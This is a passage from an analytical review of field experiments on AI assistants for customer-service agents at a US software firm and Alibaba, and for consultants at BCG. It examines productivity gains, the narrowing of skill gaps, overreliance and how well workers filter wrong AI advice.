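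The researchers ranked agents on speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the assistant, then divided them into fifths. A separate analysis grouped them by time in the job. The two halves of the table below are independent, so the entries in a row do not describe the same people.

| Baseline skill | Extra issues per hour | Time in the job | Extra issues per hour |
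|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The gain for the lowest fifth is 36%, and the paper's introduction gives 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Many articles quote gains of 14% on average and 34% for the weakest agents, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in a 2023 working paper. The average gain was also 0.30 issues per hour in that version, but the percentage later changed because the researchers divided by a lower starting average.

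The middle three groups gained about the same amount, so the levelling comes mostly from the least and most skilled groups. The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats per hour but resolved a slightly smaller share of them, so they resolved no more issues per hour than before. Their customers were also slightly less satisfied.

New agents also improved faster with the assistant. Those who had it from the start were resolving 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it is between different people, and the agents who never got the assistant may have differed in other ways.

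Regression to the mean could explain part of the levelling, because the researchers grouped agents by recent results. The equation compares agents with others who did not have the assistant, but it does not split that comparison group by skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that output rose after the rollout among low, middle and high performers, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the high performers' output. This weakens the objection, but a general rise in output could hide a modest regression effect.

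Regression to the mean is unlikely to account for most of the levelling, because the pattern is almost the same when agents are grouped by time in the job. New agents gained a lot, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. This grouping is a better test because a person's start date, unlike their recent results, doesn't depend on luck, and the equation already allows for the normal progress of new staff.

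### How the assistant could pass on expert practice

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the levelling to what the assistant had learned. The best support agents work differently from the rest, for instance by asking more questions before they offer a solution. This takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Much of their skill is tacit, meaning they cannot fully explain it, so it is hard to write into a manual. Managers held weekly coaching sessions, but they could review only a few chats and often just told agents to improve a poor performance figure.

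The company did, however, have a written record of its agents' chats and their results. The AI supplier trained GPT-3 further on these chats, labelled by outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It also trained the model to prioritize replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents. So the model could learn which replies tended to go with good outcomes, even if nobody could say why they worked.

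During a live chat, the assistant suggested replies that a good agent might have given. A new agent facing an unfamiliar payroll error would get a useful question to ask or the right document to open. An expert would gain little, because the suggestions would be close to what they usually do.

The change in the agents' writing fits this account. The researchers turned chats into embeddings, the same kind of numerical summary that the Kenyan study used, and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity between the weakest and strongest agents' chats was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. For comparison, a single agent's chats from different months scored 0.67. The weaker agents' writing changed more than the stronger agents' did, so the convergence seems to come mainly from the weaker agents.

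This doesn't prove that the assistant spread the best agents' skills. People who copy from the same model will start to sound alike whatever it was trained on, as the professionals who pasted in ChatGPT's text probably did. The assistant also improved agents' English, especially in the Philippines, and an ordinary language model might have done that without training on the company's chats. The most direct test would be to give some agents a version trained without the top performers' chats, but the study had no such group. The spread of expert practice is a good explanation for the gains, but better English and quicker access to documents may also have contributed.

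### Why weak filtering did little harm

The assistant gave agents fewer bad suggestions to filter out than an open-ended adviser would have. The company's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable, and past chats showed what had worked. When the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the agent answered without help. The Kenyan owners, by contrast, got ideas from a general model that had no record of what had worked in businesses like theirs.

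Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. The figure was about the same for weak and strong agents and rose over time in both groups.

The formula for disagreements shows how weaker agents could benefit even if they can't tell good suggestions from bad. Suppose an agent follows 38% of suggestions regardless of quality, so that g and b are both 0.38. If the assistant is right in 80% of its disagreements with a weak agent, the gain per disagreement is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.38, or about 0.23. A strong agent is right more often, so the assistant might be right in only 45% of their disagreements, and the strong agent would then lose about 0.04 per disagreement. These accuracy figures are invented, since nobody graded the suggestions, but they reproduce the observed pattern of large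 gains for the weakest agents and a small loss of quality for the best.

The study didn't test how well agents could tell good suggestions from bad ones, so it doesn't contradict the idea that weak users are poor at filtering. Weak and strong agents could follow suggestions at the same rate even if weak agents chose at random and strong agents chose well. The study does show that weak users can gain a lot from AI advice without first being taught to judge it, as long as the advice is usually better than what they would have done alone.

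Ignoring good suggestions may even have been the more common mistake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into fifths by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. Those who followed the fewest gained 0.21 issues per hour (about 10%), and those who followed the most gained 0.43 (more than 20%). The suggestions may have caused the difference, but agents could also have followed more of them because they needed them more. The researchers also found that the agents who followed the fewest at first followed many more later, which suggests that they came to find them useful.

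The results by topic also fit the idea that what matters is the assistant's skill compared with the agent's. The researchers sorted chats by how common their subject was:

| Subject of the chat | Reduction in chat length |
|---|---|
| Payroll, tax and account access (half of all chats) | 10.7% |
| Next most common subjects (25%) | 11.5% |
| Less common subjects (15%) | 13.6% |
| Rarest subjects (10%) | 11.8% |

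The largest time reduction was for moderately rare problems. Even new agents can reset a password, so help with common problems saves little time. On the rarest problems, the assistant had few past chats to learn from. On moderately rare problems, it had learned from many examples that an individual agent had not seen. The differences are small, but a second comparison shows a similar pattern. Among subjects equally common overall, the assistant saved more time on those the agent had rarely dealt with (about 14%) than on those the agent knew best (10%).

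### What happened when the assistant failed

An agent who sends suggested replies all day might learn from them or might stop thinking. The researchers used technical failures to find out which happens. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to nearly 100% that morning.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that agents' chats during such outages were 15–25% shorter than before they got the assistant. If agents had only been relying on it, their chats should have been as long as before, or longer if their skills had faded. The reduction seemed to grow over the first months of use. It appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the beginning, but not among those who had ignored most of them. The researchers suggest that agents learn by trying a new reply and seeing how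 the customer reacts, which they can't do if they reject it.

This is encouraging, but it is some of the paper's weakest evidence. Outages were rare, so the estimates vary widely. At some points after the rollout, chats during outages were almost nine minutes shorter than before, and at others they were slightly longer. Chats had also been getting shorter before agents received the assistant, by about two minutes overall and by three or four among those who would later follow its advice most closely. Some of the apparent learning could be improvement that was already under way. Because the company recorded resolved issues only by month, the researchers could measure how long these chats took but not whether the agents solved the problem.

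### Were the best agents relying on it too much?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the best agents may have overrelied on the assistant. Like weaker agents, they followed more suggestions over time, even though they gained little and their service quality fell slightly. Writing a careful reply takes effort, and an adequate one was already on the screen. If the best agents settled for it, overreliance affected the people who were probably best able to filter the suggestions.

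The study cannot confirm this, partly because it counts experts as following a suggestion even when they would have typed nearly the same reply anyway. This probably happened most often with the best agents, since the assistant imitated them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the decline could come from agents failing to adapt the suggestions to their own expertise. Reading suggestions may also have distracted good agents, even when they rejected them. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing chats in which the best agents followed a suggestion with similar chats in which they ignored one.

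Regression to the mean could also explain this result, because the researchers chose the top fifth of agents partly for their unusually high satisfaction and resolution rates. But quality also fell slightly among agents with more than a year in the job, whom the researchers grouped by experience rather than performance, so regression to the mean probably isn't the whole explanation.

The decline was not necessarily a mistake from the agents' point of view. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay, and some bonuses depended on the number of chats per hour. An agent might sensibly have accepted slightly worse replies in order to handle more customers, though this would have left the customers worse off.

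AI can help experienced agents without suggesting replies to them. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial company where an AI tool analysed agents' phone calls and gave the results to their trainers. The trainers decided what to pass on in one-to-one sessions, so agents could not blindly follow the AI during a call. Handling time fell by 17% for newer agents and 7% for longer-serving ones, and customer satisfaction did not fall and may have risen slightly. The longer-serving agents improved mainly by speaking more clearly, with fewer filler words. However, the tool was not generative AI, and only two of five teams received the new training during the study, so other changes in those two teams could have affected the results.

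A decline among the best agents could eventually affect everyone who uses an assistant like this one, because the supplier keeps training it on their chats. If experts increasingly send the assistant's suggestions, later versions will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early. But the data end in June 2021, less than a year after the main rollout began, which may be too soon to show a decline.

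## Customer-service agents at Alibaba

The best agents at the US software firm may have relied on their assistant too much, but that study didn't measure which suggestions were good. An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba came closer to doing so. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied support agents on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, who help customers after a purchase. More than three-quarters of their chats were about refunds, and most of the rest were about shipping fees or exchanges.

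Customers first deal with an ordinary chatbot, and those it cannot help can ask for a human agent. Chats with agents last just under eight minutes on average, and an agent usually has two or three open at once. After identifying the problem, the agent looks up a standard procedure, a decision tree that sets out what to reply and do.

The AI assistant, which ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen language models, helped only before that point. When a chat opened, it drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution. In the paper's example, the diagnosis is that the customer has asked to exchange an unsuitable product and is waiting for the seller's approval. The proposed solution is an offer to speed up the exchange. The agent could send the drafts with one click, edit them or ignore them.

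The trial covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave the assistant to a random 2,895 of them for four weeks from 23 January 2024, and the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover 2.56 million chats from the trial and the four weeks before it, which served as the baseline. Customers rated about 15% of these chats on a scale from one to five.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

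Agents with access to the assistant used its suggestions in only 21.5% of their chats. The average effect of access includes the chats where they didn't, so it could be small even if the suggestions helped a lot when agents used them.

Comparing the chats in which agents used a suggestion with those in which they didn't would make the assistant look worse than it was, because agents with low ratings before the trial used it more. Random assignment avoids this problem. The agents with and without access were alike on average beforehand, so any later difference between them is due to access, apart from chance. If access matters only when agents use the suggestions, its whole effect must come from the chats in which they did.

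For example, access to the suggestions raised the average rating by 0.042 points and use from zero to 22.8% of an agent's chats on an average day. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points, the estimated effect of using the suggestions in every chat instead of none. Economists call the 0.042 points the intention-to-treat effect and the 0.184 points the local average treatment effect. "Local" means the estimate applies to agents who use the tool when they get it, and it may not hold for those who would ignore it.

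| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | no change | no change |

The effects were small: access to the assistant saved about 3 seconds in identifying the problem and about 6 seconds over the whole chat. Customers were slightly happier, but about 38% of them still came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues conclude that the assistant improved customers' experience more than it improved their solutions. That is plausible, since the solutions came from standard procedures that the assistant didn't change. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from the Tuck School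 of Business at a co-author's university, describes the benefit as less routine communication for both sides. With full use of the assistant, customers did send an estimated 11% fewer pictures of their problem.

The figures for full use assume that access to the assistant changes nothing unless the agent sends one of its suggestions. This could be wrong, because an agent who reads the diagnosis and types the same thing in different words counts as a non-user. To check this, the researchers looked at agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effects. These agents became no faster at identifying problems, which supports the assumption for speed. The evidence is much less reassuring for ratings, because their estimated gain was 0.039 points, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone with access, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or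 the full effect.

### Gains for the lowest-rated and losses for the highest-rated

The researchers divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the month before the trial. The table below shows how ratings changed for agents with the assistant, followed by the estimated effects. The last column is the effect of full use multiplied by how often each group used the assistant, which is a rough estimate of the effect of access.

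| Baseline rating | Before → during trial | Change | Effect of full use | Share of chats with use | Rough effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.80 | +2.14 | 39% | +0.84 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.64 | 25% | +0.16 |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.32 | 22% | +0.07 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 → 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.13 | 18% | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.16 | −1.51 | 18% | −0.27 |

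The estimates show that the AI greatly narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger agents. Ratings rose most for the lowest fifth, did not clearly change for the second-highest fifth, and fell for the highest fifth, although its agents still had the best ratings at the end. Every group identified problems faster. With full use of the AI, chats became about 15% shorter for the lowest fifth but not detectably shorter for the highest.

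Regression to the mean could produce much of the pattern in ratings. Customers rated only about 37 chats per agent in the month before the trial, and individual ratings vary so much that chance alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points.

Every fifth included agents without the assistant, who could have served as a comparison group, but the controls that Ni and colleagues list do not include how each fifth would have changed anyway. The estimates also appear to include that change. If part of the lowest fifth's rise of 0.80 points were a natural rebound, the effect of access should be clearly smaller than 0.80, but it is about 0.84. The researchers do not discuss this problem, but they do report that the results hold when they group agents by other measures, such as speed. That is a better test for ratings, because a lucky run of ratings would not by itself put an agent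 in the top group for speed.

The average effects in the earlier table do not have this problem, since they compare everyone with access to everyone without it. The effects on repeat contacts are also less vulnerable to it, because the researchers did not use repeat contacts to form the groups. With full use, the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 4.1 percentage points for the highest fifth and hardly changed for the others. If regression to the mean were responsible, repeat contacts should also have fallen for the lowest fifth, and they did not. The highest fifth therefore probably did get slightly worse, by less than one extra returning customer per hundred at their actual rate of use.

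### A rare direct look at filtering

Ni and colleagues compared how often agents used suggestions that the paper labels "consistent" and "inconsistent". Most studies instead infer from results how well people filter advice.

"Consistent" here means only that the category of the AI's suggestion matched the category of problem the agent recorded. Agents had to record a category at the end of each chat. The researchers assigned each suggestion to one of five categories by searching it for keywords such as "refund", "shipping fee" or "repair".

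| Baseline rating | Used when consistent | Used when inconsistent | Difference in points | Reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 3.4 | 8% |
| Second fifth | 26.7% | 22.6% | 4.1 | 15% |
| Middle fifth | 23.1% | 19.7% | 3.4 | 15% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.1% | 16.0% | 3.1 | 16% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 4.2 | 21% |

The weakest agents used inconsistent suggestions 3.4 percentage points less often than consistent ones, and the strongest agents 4.2 points less often. Both gaps are small, but the strongest agents were proportionally more selective. They cut their use by about a fifth when a suggestion was inconsistent, while the weakest cut theirs by less than a tenth. The groups differed more in overall use, with the weakest agents using about twice as many suggestions of each kind.

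The formula for disagreements suggests that this selectivity is worth little. Suppose that consistent suggestions are right and inconsistent ones are wrong, so that g and b are the rates at which agents use each kind. An agent then gains from the assistant if it is right in more than b/(g + b) of their disagreements. That threshold is 48% for the weakest agents and 44% for the strongest, compared with 50% for someone who doesn't filter. The difference in filtering therefore decides who gains and who loses only if the assistant's accuracy in disagreements falls between 44% and 48%. How often the assistant is right when it disagrees with each agent matters more, but the study did not measure that.

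"Consistent" is only a rough measure of whether a suggestion was right. A suggestion can name the right kind of problem and still propose a poor solution. Because refunds make up most of the work, any suggestion that mentions a refund has a good chance of matching. The measure can also be too strict. Nearly a third of suggestions fitted none of the five categories, and some of these were generic, such as an offer of help or a note that a parcel had shipped. The researchers counted generic suggestions as inconsistent unless it was the customer's first contact, although sending "How may I help you?" is hardly a mistake.

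Agents also recorded the problem's category after seeing the suggestion. An agent who had accepted a wrong diagnosis might have recorded it as the problem, so the suggestion would be counted as consistent with the category and the agent's failure to reject it would be missed. This would make agents look better at filtering than they were, and the bias could be largest among the weakest agents, who accepted the most suggestions.

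Longer deliberation does not seem to explain why the strongest agents were more selective. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to decide about a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for the weakest, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the day and working conditions. They may have recognised the problem sooner.

### Overreliance or divided attention?

If the strongest agents at Alibaba did get worse, Ni and colleagues think overreliance is unlikely to be the cause, though it was suspected at the US firm. This is mainly because the strongest agents used the assistant in just 18% of chats and were more selective about it. In a company survey of 834 agents five months later, 62% of the highest-ranked agents found the suggestions helpful, compared with 71% of the lowest-ranked. About half of the 35 highest-ranked agents who left comments were worried about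 accuracy.

The researchers also found that agents using the assistant wrote longer and more varied messages, with a larger share of words that carry information. These changes were about the same for weak and strong agents, so the researchers saw no sign that the strongest agents' writing had deteriorated.

This evidence counts against widespread overreliance, but strong agents who seldom accepted suggestions may still have accepted them at the wrong times. The language measures would also miss a wrong diagnosis in a long, well-worded message. A more direct test would compare repeat contacts after the strongest agents accepted consistent suggestions with those after they accepted inconsistent ones.

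Ni and colleagues instead blame how strong agents handled several chats at once. They suggest that these agents used the time they saved on diagnosis to check the AI's suggestions, which led them to switch between chats more often and left customers waiting. The researchers used message timestamps to estimate how long agents were away from each chat. If an agent wrote to one customer and then to another, the time until the agent returned to the first counted as time away.

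With full use of the assistant, time away fell by about 31% for the lowest fifth of agents and rose by about 26% for the highest. The weakest agents also replied faster, but the strongest did not. The strongest agents' customers may have become slower to reply too, although the evidence for that is weaker. For the highest fifth, almost all of the increase in repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the chat, which suggests that customers had given up waiting and tried again. If they had been given a wrong solution, they would more often have come back hours or days later, once the refund had failed to arrive.

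The timing is the best evidence for this explanation, but much of the rest is doubtful. Alibaba randomised access to the assistant, not the number of chats agents handled, so the longer absences may have accompanied the decline without causing it. Impatient or unhappy customers who reply slowly also give an agent a reason to turn to another customer. Regression to the mean is another possible cause. Some agents may have earned high ratings before the trial because of an unusually quiet month, and would then have divided their attention more as their workload returned to normal.

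The part about checking is weaker still, since the strongest agents spent no more time than the weakest deciding whether to use suggestions. It also conflicts with the assumption behind the figures for full use, because if agents lose time reading suggestions they then reject, access affects chats in which they never use the assistant. Dividing the effect of access by the rate of use would then attribute all the harm to accepted suggestions and exaggerate the effect of using them.

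A later trial on Taobao gives some indirect support to the idea that attention matters. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 support workers in August 2024. Of these, 302 chosen at random had an AI system that could answer some standardised questions by itself while they supervised. In the chats these workers still handled themselves, they were away from each customer for about 6 seconds less, and ratings rose by 0.091 points. (In the chats eligible for the AI, ratings fell by 0.41 points.) Regression to the mean cannot explain the rise, because the comparison does not sort workers by their earlier ratings.

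Divided attention could account for about half of the decline in the strongest agents' ratings in the first trial. At their actual rate of use, these agents would have spent roughly 9 seconds longer away from each chat, if their chats were otherwise typical. If ratings changed in the same proportion to time away as in the second trial, theirs would drop by about 0.14 points, compared with the estimated 0.27. This rough calculation assumes that time away caused the change in ratings in both trials. Wang and colleagues also did not report results for weaker and stronger workers separately.

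The workers in the second trial earned a fee per chat, multiplied by a bonus for quality. If the agents in the first trial were paid similarly, they had a reason to handle several chats at once even when each customer got a little less attention. An experiment could test whether divided attention caused the decline by giving strong agents the assistant and randomly assigning some of them a lower limit on simultaneous chats. If it did, the decline should shrink or disappear in that group.

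## Management consultants at Boston Consulting Group

Neither customer-service study measured how often the AI was right when it disagreed with an agent. A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, partly addressed this gap through its choice of tasks. Some consultants did work that GPT-4 was good at, while others got a problem that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. The final paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Organization Science*.

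The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks on which it makes them perform worse. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. In the formula for disagreements, the share in which the AI is right can drop sharply from one task to the next without warning.

The 758 participants were early in their careers and made up about 7% of BCG's consultants without management duties. The researchers randomly gave 385 of them product-development tasks and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly divided each set of consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus an overview of prompting with instructional videos and documents. The firm gave participants a reason to try hard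 by counting honest effort towards their annual bonus and telling supervisors who had finished in the top 20%.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
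| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

### Inventing a shoe

In the product tasks, consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They had 90 minutes to do 18 tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The tasks had no single correct answer, and business students graded the responses.

GPT-4 raised the quality of consultants' work by about 32% on average, and those using it completed 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would have a higher average grade than a randomly chosen consultant without it about 93% of the time.

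The size of the gain depends on who grades the work and what they look for. The gains were even larger, at 36–39%, when design students with footwear experience graded all 18 tasks, and 12–14% when such students judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas.

The consultants did well by handing in what the AI wrote, as people had in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) scored how much of GPT-4's text each consultant kept, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The most common score was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by pasting in an answer and changing a few words. Consultants who kept more got better grades. Some may have used several prompts to improve an answer before copying it, so a high score doesn't prove that they pasted without thinking. On these tasks, though, consultants risked little by accepting whatever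 GPT-4 wrote.

### A case designed to defeat GPT-4

The business case concerned a fictional company, Kleding, with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants had up to an hour to write a note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data.

The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed to choose a brand, but details in the interviews changed how its figures should be interpreted. Suppose, as an invented example, that over three years menswear revenue rose from 40 million to 48 million and womenswear revenue from 40 million to 42 million. These figures alone favour menswear, but together with the interviews they favour womenswear. One manager mentions that menswear grew only because the company opened new shops, and that no good sites are left. Another complains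 that the most popular women's clothes sell out within weeks.

An AI that relies on the spreadsheet will recommend menswear and support its choice with accurate figures. A careful user could check every number without finding a mistake, because the error is in what the answer leaves out. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the figures in the real case correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion.

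Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and received the overview. The average drop across the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points.

These figures also limit the share of consultants GPT-4 could have misled. If it corrected nobody who would have been wrong alone, it misled 16% of those who would have been right. If it corrected everybody who would have been wrong, it must have misled 35% of those who would have been right to produce the same total. With the overview, the range is 29% to 47%. The lower figures are more realistic, since the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Even with the overview, most consultants who could solve the case alone still solved it when they had GPT-4.

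The 19-point drop comes from a single task, so it doesn't show how often AI harms consultants in their normal work. Even in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues needed several attempts to design a task that consultants would consistently do better than GPT-4. Models have improved enormously since then, and today's would probably not fail on the same task. The result is better evidence of what people do when a usually capable AI is wrong than of which tasks AI gets wrong now.

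### Why learning to prompt did not help

The prompting overview slightly improved quality on the product tasks, but on the business case, consultants who received it were correct about 11 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone.

That difference is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.08, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1 point better with the overview to 22 points worse. The overview may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much. There is much stronger evidence that consultants with both GPT-4 and the overview did worse than those with no AI.

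One possible reason is that the overview increased consultants' trust in GPT-4. On the product tasks, consultants who received it kept more of GPT-4's text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that better prompts may have produced text more worth keeping, or that the overview may have made consultants more willing to give up their own judgement. They measured copying only on the product tasks, so this evidence is indirect.

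The time spent on the business case is more direct evidence. Consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, although both groups had plenty of time left. A general gain in speed is an unlikely explanation, because consultants with the overview took slightly longer on the product tasks. They may have spent less time reading the interviews for the business case, but the experiment did not record that.

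If the overview did raise trust, that could explain why it had opposite effects on the two sets of tasks. People would accept more of GPT-4's advice whether it was right or wrong, which would help on tasks where nearly all of the advice was good and hurt on tasks where it was bad. Training people to find errors might have had a different effect, but no group in the experiment received only that kind of training.

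Another way to avoid being misled is to give the AI less of the work. The working paper describes two styles among consultants who used GPT-4 on the business case. "Centaurs" divided the work between themselves and the AI. One centaur decided which brand to recommend, collected the reasons, and only then asked GPT-4 to write the memo. "Cyborgs" used the AI throughout, for instance asking it to explain its reasoning or disagreeing with its answers. Using GPT-4 only for the writing would have protected consultants from its mistaken analysis, but the paper doesn't report whether centaurs were right more often than cyborgs.

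### Wrong answers that read well

GPT-4 also made the consultants' recommendations more persuasive, including the wrong ones. Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part rated how coherent and convincing each note was, from 1 to 10, without knowing which brand was the right choice. Notes averaged 5.9 when written without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the overview.

The published paper estimates the effect separately for right and wrong recommendations. Adding those estimates to the averages without AI gives these approximate scores:

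| Recommendation | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Wrong | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 therefore scored higher, on average, than right ones written without it. A manager who took a well-argued note as a sign of sound analysis would tend to prefer the wrong one. The consultant fails to reject the bad advice, and the well-argued note then makes the mistake harder for the next person to catch.

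Even before AI, polish was a weak clue to whether a recommendation was right. Among notes written without AI, those with right recommendations scored only about 0.6 points higher than those with wrong ones, while individual scores typically varied by about 2 points, so a reader who relied on style would often have been wrong. GPT-4 mainly made polish a worse guide for readers who compare notes written with and without it, or who still judge notes by how good ones looked before AI.

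The figures for wrong recommendations are also less reliable than the overall effect. Only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, so their average is imprecise. They may also have been weaker consultants than those who got it wrong with GPT-4, some of whom would have solved the case alone. The wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 could therefore seem better partly because better writers wrote them, although the researchers adjusted for writing quality on the baseline task.

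### Did the weaker consultants gain most?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 helped the weaker consultants most on the product tasks. Consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%, according to Harvard Business School's summary of the published version. The earlier figures, from the 2023 working paper, were 43% and 17%. The researchers had three people grade each answer for the published version instead of two, which probably explains much of the change, since the average gain from GPT-4 also fell.

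Both pairs of figures compare the scores of consultants who had GPT-4 with their own scores on the first task, in which they invented a drink. Regression to the mean could account for part of the difference, because the figures do not compare these consultants with similar ones who worked without AI.

The published results suggest this could matter a lot. Across all the consultants, those who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks, on average. That figure combines people with and without GPT-4, so the low value could mean either that scores were naturally unstable or that GPT-4 had narrowed the differences between its users' scores.

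Suppose GPT-4 had removed every difference between its users that the drink task could predict. The 0.17 would then come entirely from the third of consultants without AI, among whom a one-point lead on the drink task would predict a lead of about 0.5 later. The reported percentages imply that the two halves started roughly 0.8 points apart, so without AI they would have ended about 0.4 points apart. Even on this generous assumption, GPT-4 would have closed a gap of only about 0.4 points, while raising the average score by 1.4. This rough calculation suggests that the levelling was modest and that both halves gained a great deal.

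The percentages probably also understate the stronger consultants' gain. They imply an average score of about 4.8 on the drink task, while consultants without AI averaged 4.4 on the shoe tasks. Scores would therefore have fallen without GPT-4, perhaps because the shoe tasks were harder, so consultants who improved by 11% on their own earlier scores gained more than 11% from using it. Splitting the group without AI into the same two halves would give a proper estimate, but the paper's main results do not include that comparison.

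### Were the weaker consultants misled more?

The business case could have been a good test of whether weaker users are worse at rejecting bad advice, the favoured explanation for the losses among Kenyan business owners. The main text, tables and footnotes of the published paper contain no such test. Consultants who had solved the baseline case were about 11 points more likely to solve the second one, and those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely. Both estimates combine consultants with and without AI, so they show which consultants found the case hard, but not which ones GPT-4 misled.

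The experiment was also too small to answer the question well. If the researchers had split the consultants into halves by baseline performance, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if GPT-4 had reduced accuracy by about 25 points more in one half than in the other.

The experiment shows that strong performers can also filter AI advice poorly. BCG hires only about 1% of applicants, and it uses similar cases in its job interviews. These consultants were doing familiar work, had an incentive to do it well, and could have ignored GPT-4. A fair number still followed it to a wrong answer they would have avoided on their own.

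### What remains without the tool

A second experiment at BCG found little sign that people learned from working with AI, which might have made them better at judging its answers. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data-science problems that were beyond their usual skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. The abstract gives a sample of 573 consultants, though the trial involved 986 and only 487 submitted work on the problems.

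A randomly chosen group of consultants received ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The control group received the same amount of training in using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and other public resources. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute problems in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers scored their work against that of BCG data scientists who had no AI.

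Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Those who already had some coding skills did as well as the data scientists on coding and statistics, but a large gap remained on prediction.

Afterwards, the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The comparison fits, but the result doesn't show that people learned nothing from ChatGPT. The control group had spent the same time working on the problems with other resources, and may have learned just as much. The test also came straight after the work, so it didn't measure the effects of months of regular use.

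This trial also gives more direct evidence about filtering. Consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve, and they were more overconfident in it. A few hours of successful use seem to have made them worse at locating the jagged frontier. This supports the suspicion that BCG's prompting overview raised trust more than judgement, although these consultants received both training and practice, so either could have caused the overconfidence.

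*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of professionals working with AI agents, in which trust in the agents rose more with use among less skilled workers. Workers in the top quarter by skill did better than the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27%. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers estimated workers' skill from the same results. It is also unclear whether the less skilled workers' extra trust was a mistake, since the agent often did better without them.

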